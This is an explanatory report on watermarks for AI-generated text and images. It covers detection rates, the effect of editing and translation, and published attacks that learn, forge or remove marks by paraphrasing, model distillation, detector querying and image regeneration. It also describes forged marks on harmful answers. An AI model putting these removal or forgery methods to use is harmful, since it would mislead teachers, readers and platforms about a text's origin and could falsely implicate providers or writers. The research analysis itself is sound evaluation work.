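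Watermarks get the second-highest grade for effectiveness, "very high performance", because they flag few human texts and find most AI ones. They also get the second-highest grade for coping with short passages, although Puccetti warns that performance drops sharply below about 30 to 50 words. Signed metadata gets the top grade on both scales, but only for text inside a document format such as PDF or HTML. Software that guesses from style alone does worse.

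Most of the research behind these grades uses a false positive rate of 1%, which would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million human texts. Puccetti notes that a provider with heavy traffic might want fewer than one in a million flagged by mistake.

Robustness combines how well tested a method is with how much editing it withstands. On the editing scale, a method gets the top grade only if detection doesn't weaken until half the words have changed. TextGrain would probably score near the bottom, since replacing one word in ten with a synonym cuts detection from 92% to 66%.

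More surprisingly, the scale for testing gives its lowest grade to methods that rest on theory alone and its highest to methods that have worked with large numbers of real users. Puccetti uses the impossibility theorem to justify this ordering, arguing that Harel-Canada and colleagues later found marks that resisted the attack in practice. The scale makes sense for ordinary use, but millions of users who never try to remove a mark provide no evidence about the few who do. Cryptographers, by contrast, trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed.

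Reliability covers how consistently a method works across different uses, and how hard it is for outsiders to learn the mark and forge it. Puccetti finds that a watermark that survives editing also survives edits that change the meaning, so a third party can alter a marked text to say something vile and the watermark will still point to the provider. A signature avoids this problem because any change to the text invalidates it, but anyone can remove it. According to Puccetti, existing methods come close to meeting each requirement separately, but none meets them all.

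Combining the two kinds of mark doesn't fully solve this, since a forger can delete the signed record and then alter the watermarked text. The study still concludes that current techniques are "effective, robust and reliable", with a few weaknesses. That conclusion is more favorable than its findings justify, because being easy to forge and easy to remove are serious weaknesses in a mark.

No method works across providers unless they cooperate. Puccetti proposes a central checking service that would look for a signed record and, if it found none, send the text to every participating provider's detector. This would be convenient, but it would produce more false positives. With ten independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, an unmarked text would have almost a 10% chance of being flagged at least once. Each detector would therefore need a much stricter threshold, and would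 miss more marked text.

### Objections and replies

The people who do the most damage with AI content are often the ones most willing to remove a mark. If 90% of casual users but only 10% of propagandists leave the mark in place, a detector that finds nearly nine in ten AI posts overall will still miss nine in ten of the propagandists' posts. Defenders reply that much misuse involves little effort. *Mark My Words*, a Berkeley benchmark cited by Hamamoto, argues that a student trying to skip homework is unlikely to go through several rounds of rewriting and translation. OpenAI also uses marks alongside usage policies, classifiers and reporting channels, so it doesn't depend on them to catch a careful forger. This reply is convincing for homework and platform statistics, but it effectively concedes the objection in cases like a fabricated recording of a candidate on the eve of an election.

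People may also take a missing mark as proof that a human made something. Suppose half the essays in a pile come from a marked model and the detector finds 80% of those, with a false positive rate of 1%. The chance that an essay without a detected mark came from the model is then about 17%. If the writers have changed a quarter of the words, which cuts textGrain's detection rate to 17%, the chance is about 46%, so the missing mark is almost no evidence that a human wrote the essay. The inference is weaker still if some essays come from models that add no mark.

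The providers all warn against this mistake. OpenAI's public checker for images gives no definitive answer when it finds no signal, and Google's detector for developers can return "uncertain". These designs are sensible, but they can't control what readers assume. As more AI content carries marks, it becomes more natural to trust unmarked content, which increases the reward for removing a mark.

A forged mark can also harm the innocent, by making a company appear to have produced hateful text or a writer appear to have used AI. Providers reply that a forger can't use their watermarks to frame a particular customer, because the marks contain nothing that identifies a user, but that doesn't prevent either of these harms. Anthropic says a detected mark is "not fully conclusive", and Hamamoto advises employers and universities never to let a detector alone decide a hiring, academic or legal case.

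Restricting access to detectors helps somewhat, because it keeps casual accusers from running checks on their neighbours. But the organisations eligible for Anthropic's private preview include law enforcement and educational organisations, where a mistaken result could lead to someone losing a degree or facing a criminal investigation. Signed records are better where forgery is the main danger, and Puccetti suggests metadata-based marking for sensitive material such as AI-generated medical documents.

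## Key reuse: can a text watermark be learned from its own output?

The Soviet office broke the rule that made its cipher secure when it printed duplicate pads, but a watermark provider has to reuse one key across millions of answers. The detector receives a paragraph with no record of when the model wrote it or for whom, so it has to rebuild the pattern from the key alone.

If every answer had its own key, the detector would have to try them all, and the false positives would add up. With a million keys, keeping the overall false positive rate at 1 in 1,000 means holding each test to 1 in a billion. In the two-list scheme, this raises the required z-score from about 3.1 to about 6, so a passage has to be nearly four times as long to be detected. Even a million keys would cover only a small part of what a popular chatbot writes.

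Marked text should not reveal the hashed key, but it can reveal the pattern, because the same preceding words always produce the same bias. Suppose a model would choose "overcast" half the time after a certain word, and the mark raises that to 88%. In 20 marked sentences containing that word, "overcast" would follow it about 18 times instead of 10, which is enough for an outsider to guess that "overcast" is green after that word.

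A watermark is harder to learn from its output when the hash includes more of the preceding tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each possible one-token context appears an average of 480 times in 24 million tokens of watermarked text. There are 2.5 billion possible two-token contexts, so each appears only about 0.01 times on average. SynthID's text method uses four tokens, which gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ contexts. But language is repetitive, so common phrases still appear often enough to reveal some information about the watermark.

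An outsider can learn a watermark's pattern this way even when everyone follows the specification, so this is a design failure. Its seriousness depends on how much it costs to learn the pattern. It could become a practice failure if a specification capped how much text a provider could watermark with one key and the provider exceeded the cap.

One published scheme is closer to a reused one-time pad because its key is a list of random numbers that the software uses for one text after another. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a way to estimate the key itself from the model's outputs.

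### The two-list schemes

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev of ETH Zurich made the first full study of this problem in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024). The attacker in their study knew how the scheme worked but not the key, and saw only the marked model's answers. They knew of no live text watermark at the time, so they marked a laboratory copy of Llama 2 7B and used another small open model, Mistral 7B, to write the forgeries. The attack needed 30,000 answers, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices.

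A forgery counted as a success only if GPT-4 judged the text good enough and a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 accepted it. The main target was SelfHash, a later version of the two-list scheme that experts then thought was safe from forgery. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on writing prompts. The marked model refused all 100 requests in a harmful set, but the attack produced harmful answers carrying that model's mark 83% of the time. When the attack learned from 1,000 answers, which would cost about $1.40, roughly 40% of the forgeries passed at a far stricter false positive rate of 1 in a million.

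SelfHash takes three preceding tokens and the candidate token as input, but the colour depends only on the candidate and one of those four, so the same list comes up often. A version that adds the hashes of all three preceding tokens resisted forgery better, though 54% to 63% of forgeries against it still passed.

The attacker could also use what they learned to remove the watermark. On long texts, a standard paraphrasing program removed the SelfHash mark while keeping the meaning in at most 2% of cases. When the attacker steered the program away from words that were probably green, it succeeded in 79% to 90% of cases. A single $42 purchase enabled both attacks on SelfHash, although many researchers had assumed that a scheme gives up resistance to one to gain resistance to the other.

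### SynthID's text method

Google's method did better against the same attack. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (December 2024) ran the attack against a laboratory copy of Llama 2 7B marked with the published default settings. They again used 30,000 answers of 800 tokens each and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Only 4% of the forgeries succeeded.

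The team added SynthID's features to a two-list scheme one at a time to see which helped. With the starting scheme, which used a context of three tokens, 82% of forgeries succeeded. A longer context cut that to 15%, and adding the knockout tournament cut it to 9%. The team suspected that the tournament helped because the attack assumes that every favoured word gets the same boost, which isn't true under the tournament. Finally, the team added a rule that switches the mark off whenever the preceding tokens have already occurred in the same answer. That cut the success rate to 4%, because the attacker's collection contained less of the pattern.

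With three times as many answers, which would cost about $126 at the earlier prices, success rose back to 15%. The team had not adapted its attack to SynthID, so a specialist might do better. A 15% rate is of little use to a forger who can't tell which attempts worked, but one with access to the detector can keep only those that pass. If attempts succeed independently, 20 tries at 15% produce at least one success 96% of the time. In the 2024 study, using the detector to choose the best of five attempts on SelfHash raised success from 82% to 99%. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all keep their full text detectors private, which does more to prevent forgery than one would guess from the 4% figure.

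SynthID's longer context accounts for most of its resistance to forgery, but also for much of its weakness to removal. If a token's score depends on the four tokens before it, changing one token disturbs five scores, compared with two for a one-token context. In the same tests, an ordinary paraphraser removed the SynthID mark from texts of about 1,000 tokens more than 90% of the time, without first learning anything about the watermark.

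None of these forgery and removal tests were run on Gemini, whose app and website are not suited to thousands of similar prompts. Jovanović and colleagues did, however, test Gemini 1.5 for a watermark through its API. They found no reliable sign of one, which fits Google's statement that it was then watermarking only text from the app and the website. When they ran SynthID themselves, they could detect its mark just by prompting the model. Anthropic's watermark is a version of the published SynthID method, so the results are also relevant to Claude unless its settings differ.

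The choice of detector also affects how often forgeries succeed. Dathathri and colleagues trained a detector to recognize a particular model's marked answers. It cut the success rate of the strongest forgery attack from 15% to 5%, partly because the forger writes with a different model. *TextSeal* (2026), which describes a rival watermark, rejects the trained detector because a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation, and a simple average of the tournament digits allows a standard statistical test.

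But the simple average becomes vulnerable as the number of tournament rounds grows, as Omidi, Dong and Wang proved in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, a 2026 conference paper. This is probably because early rounds use up most of the model's freedom of choice, so later rounds add digits that carry almost no signal. They also describe an attack that needs no inside access and that they say can "completely break" the method. The abstract names no live product as a target. The flaw is in the design of the scoring, and a provider that gives the early rounds more weight, as the weighted average in the ETH tests did, may already avoid part of it.

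### Cheaper forgeries, and doubts about the numbers

*DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can forge a watermark with less knowledge than earlier attacks required. A model trained on watermarked text picks up the watermark, so the attacker collects about 10,000 watermarked answers and trains a small model on them, without needing the detector or any knowledge of the scheme. In tests against laboratory copies marked with SynthID's method, at least 80% of the forgeries on creative-writing prompts passed as watermarked at a nominal false positive rate of 0.1%.

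They concluded that the attack can imitate the bias of any watermark, but their own figures support this less strongly. On book reports, only 1% to 8% of the SynthID forgeries passed. On the creative-writing prompts, the detector flagged 2% to 10% of unmarked text, though its setting should have limited this to one text in a thousand. Because the test was so much looser than intended, the 80% is not comparable with the 4% from ETH, which also excluded badly written forgeries.

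Most of the tests also used victim and attacker models from the same Llama family. When the victims were OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and Microsoft's Phi-4, success against the two-list scheme dropped from 75% or more to between 35% and 42%. Somebody forging Claude's mark would face the same difficulty, since Anthropic publishes no small models related to Claude.

*RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cut the number of examples to 100, each pairing an unmarked text with the marked model's rewrite of it. The rewrites would cost well under a dollar at the 2024 prices, and training took an hour and a half on four workstation graphics cards. The attacker again had no detector and no information about the watermarking scheme.

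In tests on laboratory copies of six schemes, the best small model, trained on 100 examples, forged 62% of texts for one scheme that, like SynthID's, preserves the watermarked model's probabilities on average. An earlier method trained on 10,000 examples forged 6%. Doubling the small model's examples to 200 *lowered* its success on that scheme to 25%, though its results on the two-list schemes were steadier, at 50% to 58%. SynthID's method was not among the six, so its longer context may give it some protection. But limiting how many questions a customer may ask won't stop an attacker who needs only a hundred.

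Other groups have also had trouble reproducing the original ETH result. When An and colleagues ran the 2024 method against a two-list scheme, 4% to 28% of the forgeries passed, compared with more than 80% in the original. Part of the gap probably comes from the strength of the watermark, since a stronger mark is easier to learn and to detect. The ETH group's later work set δ, the bonus for green words, to 4 for contexts of three tokens "to ensure high spoofing rates", whereas An and colleagues used 3. With a δ of 4, a model choosing between a green word and a non-green word that are otherwise equally likely picks the green one about 98% of the time.

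### How much access the attacker needs

*MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) is the most careful comparison of attacks so far. They sorted attacks by the access each one needs and ran them on laboratory copies of six schemes, including SynthID's, on three open models. They counted an attack as successful only if an automatic judge found the resulting text good enough.

That last condition changes the ranking. One removal attack on SynthID's method used the marked model's own probabilities for each word, which is more access than most outsiders have. It removed the mark from 186 of 191 passages, but only 49 of the results, about one in four, were still acceptable. Ordinary rewriting by another language model, with no special access, removed the mark from 178 of 192 passages, and 170 of the results were acceptable.

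Li and colleagues tested the learning-based attacks only on the two-list family of watermarks. They used five of these attacks to remove watermarks. The best one outperformed the strongest general paraphraser at two of four settings, by 13 and 3 percentage points, and did slightly worse at the other two. The other four attacks did worse than the paraphraser at all four settings. Someone who only wants to remove a watermark therefore has little reason to learn it first.

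Forging a watermark requires learning it, and success depended heavily on the attacker's access. The ETH method, which used only collected answers, had 0% to 1% of its forgeries accepted. De-Mark, whose attacker asks the marked model chosen questions and sees its word probabilities, had 98% to 100% accepted, or 47% to 64% after the quality check. When An and colleagues ran De-Mark with and without the probabilities, it still forged 70% to 90% of texts without them. The ability to ask chosen questions seems to matter more, and no provider can withhold that from its customers.

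*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study published in October, supports the view that context length matters. On laboratory copies, attackers who learned from outputs alone forged most texts when the context was two tokens, and at most 3% when it was three.

They also measured how much a public detector would help an attacker. If the detector showed a score for every word, an attacker who had learned nothing beforehand could forge up to 79% of texts. If it returned only yes or no, forgery stayed at roughly chance level. A detector that returns one overall score is nearly as dangerous as one that scores each word, because an attacker can work out a word's contribution from how the total changes. A yes-or-no answer helped modestly with removal, raising the success rate of rewriting from 70–95% to 81–99%, mostly because the attacker knew when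 to stop.

### Several keys at once

An obvious defence is to spread the output over several keys, so that each pattern appears less often. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed on laboratory copies of watermarking schemes that this makes the watermark harder to learn but easier to remove. Each key favours different words, so the biases tend to cancel over many answers to the same question, leaving word choices close to the unmarked model's. An attacker can exploit this with a number of queries proportional to the length of the text. In one of their examples, a short biography of Alan Turing, the z-score fell from 5.98 to 2.40, below the usual detection threshold of 4, and the text still read well.

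More keys also bring back the problem of repeated testing. A handful of keys adds little to that problem, but it slows the learner only roughly in proportion to the number of keys, and tripling the number of answers was cheap in the SynthID tests.

Milis and colleagues instead used two keys to catch forgeries. The provider publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other private, and the software picks between the two at random for each word. A forger who tunes a text against the public detector strengthens only the public key's watermark, and the provider can see the imbalance. The defence caught most simple forgeries, but when the forger knew about the imbalance test and tuned the text less aggressively, up to 45% of forgeries still passed both checks.

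The arrangement weakens detection somewhat. If only half the words carry the public pattern, the excess in the z-score formula halves, and the public detector needs roughly four times as much text to reach the same confidence level.

### Limits on the detector

Pang and colleagues treated access to the detector as a danger in itself. An attacker who could see its scores needed a number of checks proportional to the length of the text, which means hundreds or thousands for a page. Limiting the number of checks would therefore hinder attackers, but it would also hinder newsrooms and researchers who have large batches of text to examine.

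One proposed defense is to add a little random noise to the detector's reported score, enough to hide the effect of a single word. The noise has to depend on the text itself, so that someone who submits the same passage a hundred times gets the same answer and can't average the noise away. The defense was found to counter forgery well, but it makes the score less exact for honest users, which matters most for short passages near the threshold.

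Neither measure stops the simplest forgery, a small edit that changes the meaning of a marked text. It requires no learning and no detector, only a single genuine answer. Puccetti warned about this attack, and Pang and colleagues tested it. They had GPT-4 make each marked text false by changing fewer than three words. The z-score stayed above 4 in 94% of cases. Of 100 results they read themselves, 92 were fluent and wrong. One described Turing as an American born in 1950 and had exactly the same score as the true version.

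*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) proposes putting two marks in every token, a sturdy one that survives editing and a fragile one that editing breaks. If the sturdy mark is present and the fragile one is broken, somebody has changed the text since the model wrote it. This would expose the altered Turing biography, but it would give the same result if a user had corrected a typo, so it can't show bad intent.

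### Tests for forged text

A forger who learns a watermark from examples learns it unevenly. Common word sequences appear often in the examples, so the forger gets their colours right, but has to guess the colours of rare ones. The real watermark assigns colours using the key, regardless of how common a sequence is. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to detect forgeries, with a statistical test of whether green words cluster in familiar phrases more than they would in genuinely watermarked text.

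Genuine text also shows some link between the two, because a very familiar phrase often leaves the model no choice of words, so the mark can't be added. The more reliable version of the test allows for this by having the provider's model continue the first 25 tokens of the suspect text and comparing the result with the suspect text. Every check therefore requires running the model.

When set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine texts as forged, the test detected between 91% and 100% of forgeries at 3,000 tokens, or about 2,250 words, and between 16% and 62% at 500 tokens. Several texts from one source can be joined, so the test suits a campaign of fake articles much better than a single fake letter. The ETH tests of SynthID's method, which included 2,000 attempted forgeries, found the same kind of traces.

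The test is not guaranteed to catch a forger who knows about it and learns the pattern more evenly. It is also useless if the key has leaked, because a forger with the key leaves no such traces. And since the test requires the key, only the provider can run it, although the provider has the most to gain from calling an embarrassing text a forgery.

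## Paraphrase, translation and editing

Losing a watermark is probably far more common than forging one, and it usually involves no attacker. Someone edits, translates or shortens a marked answer, and the mark fades or disappears. When Google published its text watermark in 2024, *Watermark for LLM-Generated Text* (Schneier, 2024) identified two difficulties with such marks: how much text the detector needs and how well the mark survives later editing. The two are closely linked because every edit destroys evidence that only more text can replace.

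### What a changed word costs

In the two-list scheme, replacing one word spoils two tests, its own and the next word's. Kirchenbauer and colleagues worked out the worst case for a 1,000-token passage that starts out entirely green. Changing 200 tokens can turn at most 400 red, and the other 600 still give a z-score of about 6.3, well above the usual threshold of 4. An ordinary editor does less damage per word, because half of the replacement words will be green by luck, but ordinary marked text also starts with fewer green tokens.

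Schemes that look back over more words lose more. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, a Meta study from October, give the share *s* of positions that survive when an editor replaces a fraction *e* of the tokens at random and the scheme hashes the *k* tokens before each one:

$$s \approx (1-e)^{k+1}$$

If the scheme hashes three preceding tokens, replacing 10% of the text leaves about 66% of the positions intact, and replacing 25% leaves about 32%.

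The detector can't identify the positions an editor has spoiled, so it counts them too, and they add only noise. The passage's score falls to roughly *s* times what it was. Because the score grows with the square root of length, recovering the loss takes 1/s² times as much text. That is 2.3 times as much after a 10% edit and ten times as much after a 25% edit. With a 25% edit, a 400-token passage would have to run to 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words.

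Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that OpenAI's textGrain scheme obeys the same square law. They also found that predictable text weakens textGrain's detection more than that of Gumbel-max, an older method in which the key completely determines each word. When the probability of the most likely next word usually rises from 80% to 90%, the room for choice halves. In heavily edited text, detection then requires about four times as much text with textGrain and about twice as much with Gumbel-max. They attribute this to textGrain's particular construction, because they designed a toy scheme that keeps as much variety and stays detectable where textGrain does not.

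A better detector would help only a little. OpenAI's detector adds up one score per word, and Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee showed that with textGrain's default settings, this sum detects the watermark in long enough texts wherever any test could. They propose a test whose miss rate falls faster as the text gets longer, but it can't detect a watermark that the sum would miss at every length.

### How far textGrain's detection falls

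OpenAI's detection rates of 80% for 200-token psychology passages and 95% for 400-token ones, at a 1% false positive rate, were for unedited text. OpenAI also tested the effect of editing on 400-token passages. According to 樊, detection fell from 92% before editing to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. Replacing a quarter of the words is a thorough edit, but probably not an unusual one for somebody making a draft their own.

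The square law roughly predicts these numbers. If scores follow a bell curve and textGrain hashes three preceding tokens, as it did in Meta's tests, detection should fall from 92% to 55% and then to 13%. Actual detection rates are a little higher, probably because some passages start far above the threshold.

textGrain's code was not public in October, so Sander and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's technical report. They had an open model with 9 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B, write 1,000 answers of 200 tokens to everyday questions. They set the false positive rate at 1 in 1,000, ten times stricter than OpenAI's, then replaced words at random or had a small open model paraphrase the answers. The table gives the share of answers in which the detector still found the mark.

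| Scheme | Unedited | 10% of words replaced | 20% replaced | Paraphrased by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain (rebuilt) | 91% | 63% | 24% | 5% |
| TextSeal | 82% | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| TextSeal2 | 92% | 64% | 27% | 6% |
| TextSeal2, stronger setting | 94% | 71% | 31% | 7% |

The paraphrasing model needed only the text, and it is small enough to run on a good laptop. It removed almost all of the watermark under every scheme, however well the scheme did on clean text. Meta has a rival watermark to promote, but paraphrasing removed it as completely as it removed OpenAI's.

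On clean text, Meta's copy of textGrain detected 91% of 200-token answers, while OpenAI's original detected 80% at a looser threshold. The choice of model probably explains much of the gap. With a larger model from the same family, Qwen3.5-27B, Meta's copy detected only 71%, which fits the earlier observation that larger models vary less in their choice of words. Lowering the temperature, which keeps a model closer to its most likely words, cut detection to 55%. Many business customers set the temperature themselves, so a watermark can be weak before anyone edits the text.

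Sander and colleagues measured a larger effect from subject matter. At a false positive rate of 1%, the rebuilt textGrain detected 46% of short Python programs. On competition mathematics, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 3% of solutions from their first 256 tokens and 38% from their first 2,048. A long proof can therefore provide less evidence of a watermark than a short paragraph about psychology.

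Watermark detection in unedited text keeps improving. On 2 December, Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reported that the company's new watermark was detected in 91% to 95% of its model's 256-token outputs at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ahead of textGrain, SynthID's text method and TextSeal2. OpenAI had said in October that its own textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tested, and Meta ranks its own scheme level with textGrain or ahead of it. Each company's tests favour its own watermark. Meta's table suggests that these gains hardly matter once another model has reworded the text.

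### Full paraphrases and translations

Earlier results were more favorable to watermarking. In 2023, experiments on the two-list scheme showed that a paraphrase usually keeps fragments of the original wording, so the detector can recover the signal from a longer passage. After people reworded marked text by hand, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. *Mark My Words*, a Berkeley benchmark from December 2023, found that detecting the same scheme's mark in unaltered Llama 2 text took fewer than 100 tokens, and that the mark stood up well to simple changes.

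Part of the disagreement with the 2026 results comes from how researchers measured success. The 2023 experiments found an AUROC above 0.85 for 200-token passages that GPT-3.5 or purpose-built programs had paraphrased. If the scores of marked and unmarked text follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 finds only about 20% of the marked passages at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 5% at 0.1%. Meta's 5% for paraphrased textGrain is the same result, reported as a detection rate instead of an AUROC.

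More text helps a detector only if some of the watermark survives paraphrasing. If a paraphrase leaves 10% of the positions intact, the detector needs a hundred times as much text as it would without the paraphrase, which only a source that publishes a lot can supply.

Translation removes almost all of a text watermark. The detector looks for links between particular tokens and the tokens before them, and a German version of an English answer has hardly any of the same tokens. Names and figures may carry over, but the model had little choice about those, so they held little of the mark. Translating the text back into English doesn't restore the original token choices. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that paraphrasing, back-translation and mixing in other text could each significantly weaken detection of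 SynthID's text watermark.

One proposal adds a second mark that depends on the text's meaning as well as its words, which raised F1 by an average of 11.1% across the proposal's own tests. This kind of mark is the most plausible way to survive translation, because translators try to preserve meaning. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all use marks that work on individual word choices.

In August 2024, OpenAI said that its earlier, unreleased detector worked very well despite minor changes, including paraphrasing (The Decoder, 2024). This is compatible with Meta's 5% only if OpenAI meant rewording an occasional sentence.

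### Ordinary handling

A press officer might draft an announcement with ChatGPT, which a colleague then tightens, a service translates and a news site summarizes. None of them is trying to hide anything, but the summary is no more likely to carry OpenAI's watermark than if someone had tried to remove it.

If a second model watermarks its own output, rewriting a text from beginning to end replaces the first model's watermark with the second's. When Claude rewrites a ChatGPT draft this way, OpenAI's detector finds nothing. The new watermark still shows that AI was involved, but anyone using it to trace a false claim to its source will go to the wrong company.

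Human writing can also pick up a watermark when a model edits it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, reported that Claude's watermark flags text that the model only proofread, while a publisher can run a fully AI-written article without a label. A light correction adds very little signal, but "proofreading" can also mean asking the model to smooth a whole page, which can add more.

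Pasting a watermarked paragraph into a longer document hides the watermark without changing a word. A 200-token passage with 128 green tokens, 28 more than expected by chance, has a z-score of about 4 by itself. In a 2,000-token report that is otherwise human-written, those 28 extra tokens give a z-score of about 1.3. Sander and colleagues describe a detector that searches overlapping stretches of the document instead of scoring it as a whole. If the shortest stretch were 50 tokens, it would run about 160 tests on this report. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, it could flag only stretches that score about 3.8 or more, so it would barely detect the paragraph, and only if one of the stretches lined up with it.

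The scheme can also estimate how much a text has been edited by combining keys that look back over different numbers of preceding words. Edits break the longer stretches first, so the difference between the keys' scores indicates the rate of editing. In a test that replaced 12% of the tokens in 1,000 answers, the estimate was 11.7%. For a single 200-token answer, the estimate is useful only up to about 5% editing. The extra keys also make the watermark more fragile. After the same 12% edit, detection was 33%, against 58% for the ordinary version. That trade-off might be acceptable for a platform studying millions of posts, but not for a teacher checking one essay.

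It is unclear how often marked text goes through steps like these. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) describes AI-generated writing as becoming ubiquitous in school assignments, company documents and consumer reviews, but doesn't count how much of it a person or another model reworks afterwards. Anecdotes are easy to find. In African Tech Roundup's *The badge says "fully human"*, a columnist used four AI tools on a workflow and got a verdict of 0% AI from Pangram's scanner on the newsletter platform Substack. The columnist also considered the piece human, so the scanner may have been right. No survey seems to have measured how often marked text is reworked, and the argument that marks need only survive ordinary use depends on that rate.

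Software that judges style may work better than watermarks on text that a second model has rewritten, because the text still reads like AI. Jabarian and Imas tested four such detectors. On their texts, Pangram's almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, and it largely held up on passages of under 50 words and on text from "humanizer" tools, which try to disguise AI writing. The other detectors were less consistent. The test dates from August 2025, though, and a style detector can't prove which company's model wrote a text.

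### Design failure or out-of-scope loss?

The losses above occur even when no key leaks and the provider's software works as specified, so they are not practice failures. An operator could add a practice failure, for example by ignoring the designers' advice and using settings tuned on English for Finnish text. How to classify the losses above depends on what each scheme claimed to withstand.

The size of the change to a text is a better guide than the editor's motive to whether a lost watermark counts as a failure. Google's warning that its mark is not meant to stop motivated adversaries suggests that motive matters, but detection uses only the words. If someone replaces a quarter of them with synonyms, textGrain's detector usually misses the mark, whether that person is a careful editor or a cheating student. It would be odd to call the same loss a failure in one case and out of scope in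 the other.

A text mark should withstand a light edit. Anthropic expects some of Claude's mark to remain after one, and the European Commission's (2026) text-marking study, published in May, counts resilience to editing as part of the robustness that the AI Act calls for. textGrain's loss after a 10% edit is therefore a design failure, though it is partial and a longer passage can largely repair it. OpenAI could reply that it published the figure and never promised more. Publishing it was honest, but disclosure doesn't put a weakness out of scope, since any scheme could then avoid failure by documenting its weaknesses.

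For now, a mark lost in ordinary translation is an out-of-scope loss, because Google and OpenAI both warn that translation weakens their marks. This is awkward in the EU, where translating a text is as ordinary as correcting it. The classification could change without any provider making a new promise. If marks that depend on meaning become able to survive translation, the Act's standard of what is feasible would rise, and the loss would count as a design failure for a provider that kept a word-level mark.

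A full rewrite by another model is the most disputed case. The lost watermark arguably shouldn't count as a failure, because a text watermark records that a particular model chose particular words, and after a full rewrite that model has chosen none of them. If ChatGPT wrote the original, OpenAI's detector is right to find nothing, and a surviving watermark would attribute another company's sentences to OpenAI. This is a better argument than Anthropic's doubt about whether completely rewritten text is still AI-generated, which doesn't apply when the rewriter is an AI.

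A teacher runs a detector to learn whether the student wrote the essay, and a reader runs one to learn whether a machine produced the article. Hardly anyone runs one to learn who chose the words. Paraphrasing doesn't change the answer to the teacher's question or the reader's, and it may preserve every claim and the order of the argument. It takes only one request to a model that adds no watermark, rather than the long random walk in the impossibility theorem.

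Both arguments are right about different things. The rewrite defeats the first provider's scheme, but this failure is outside the scheme's scope, since no word-level mark is designed to survive the replacement of every word. Whether marking works across providers depends on the second model. If that model marks its text, a check across several providers can still detect that AI was involved. If it is an unmarked model on somebody's own computer, nothing the first provider does to its word choices will help.

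EU regulators have not settled how to distinguish AI-assisted content from AI-generated content. According to aicentral's *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, the first draft of the EU's code tried to separate the two, but the drafters could not find a workable definition. The second draft dropped the distinction in favour of rules on how labels should look and where they should go.

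## Image watermarks: removal, forgery and public detectors

A language model that rewords a marked text usually destroys the mark, and an image model that redraws a marked picture can do the same. Ordinary handling damages marks in pictures much less than marks in text, though deliberate removal is a harder test. In July 2026 a fabricated image of the US senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms as screenshots, and its SynthID watermark was still readable, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

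### What an image watermark keeps secret

An image watermark like Google's relies on its trained networks and the pattern of small pixel changes its decoder has learned to detect, instead of the short key used in a text scheme.

An image can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The decoder divides that space into regions it reports as marked and unmarked, and the encoder moves each image a short distance into the marked region. Anyone who knows roughly which direction the encoder moves images can reverse the change to remove the mark, or apply it to a genuine photograph to forge one.

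Rough knowledge is enough because the decoder has to tolerate compression and cropping, so it also accepts approximate matches. Cox and colleagues' warning about nearly correct guesses therefore matters more for image marks than for text marks.

If the encoder adds the same pattern *w* to every picture, the pattern can leak. A single photograph hides it well, because a pixel's brightness varies far more between photographs than the pattern changes it. An average over *n* marked photographs hides it much less well:

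$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i+w)=w+\bar{x},\qquad \text{spread of }\bar{x}\approx\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here σ is how much a pixel typically varies from one photograph to the next. If σ is 50 brightness levels out of 256 and the pattern shifts the pixel by one level, the variation left in the average is 5 levels after 100 photographs and half a level after 10,000, when the pattern begins to show. A text watermark can be learned in a similar way from many answers written with one key. Image providers can't avoid reusing the pattern either, because the decoder has to read a picture without knowing where it came from.

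In 2024 Pei Yang and colleagues at the National University of Singapore tested averaging on twelve published schemes. Averaging revealed the pattern in schemes whose mark did not depend on the picture's content, and the team could then remove the mark with little visible damage. They could also use the pattern recovered from Tree-Ring to forge its mark on clean pictures. The attack needed a collection of marked pictures and very little computing. The team did not try it on a company's live service.

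A designer can make averaging much less useful by making the pattern depend on the picture, so that the patterns mostly cancel out. Gowal and colleagues trained SynthID's encoder this way, penalizing it whenever a mark lifted from one picture worked on another. They also wanted some randomness in the marks on simple or predictable pictures, where an attacker might guess what the unmarked version looks like, and they suggested leaving nearly uniform pictures unmarked. The encoder has to include these protections from the start, because Google can't change the patterns in pictures already in circulation.

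### Removal by redrawing

In 2023 Xuandong Zhao and colleagues published a *regeneration attack*, which adds random noise to a watermarked picture to disrupt the mark, then uses a generative model to restore the picture. It required only the marked picture and a freely available model. On RivaGAN, one of the four research schemes they attacked, it removed more than 90% of the marks, while older attacks such as compression removed almost none.

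They also proved a limit on what any detector can do after such an attack. If the marked and unmarked versions of a picture are a distance Δ apart, and the attacker adds noise of size σ, then

$$\text{detection rate}\le\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

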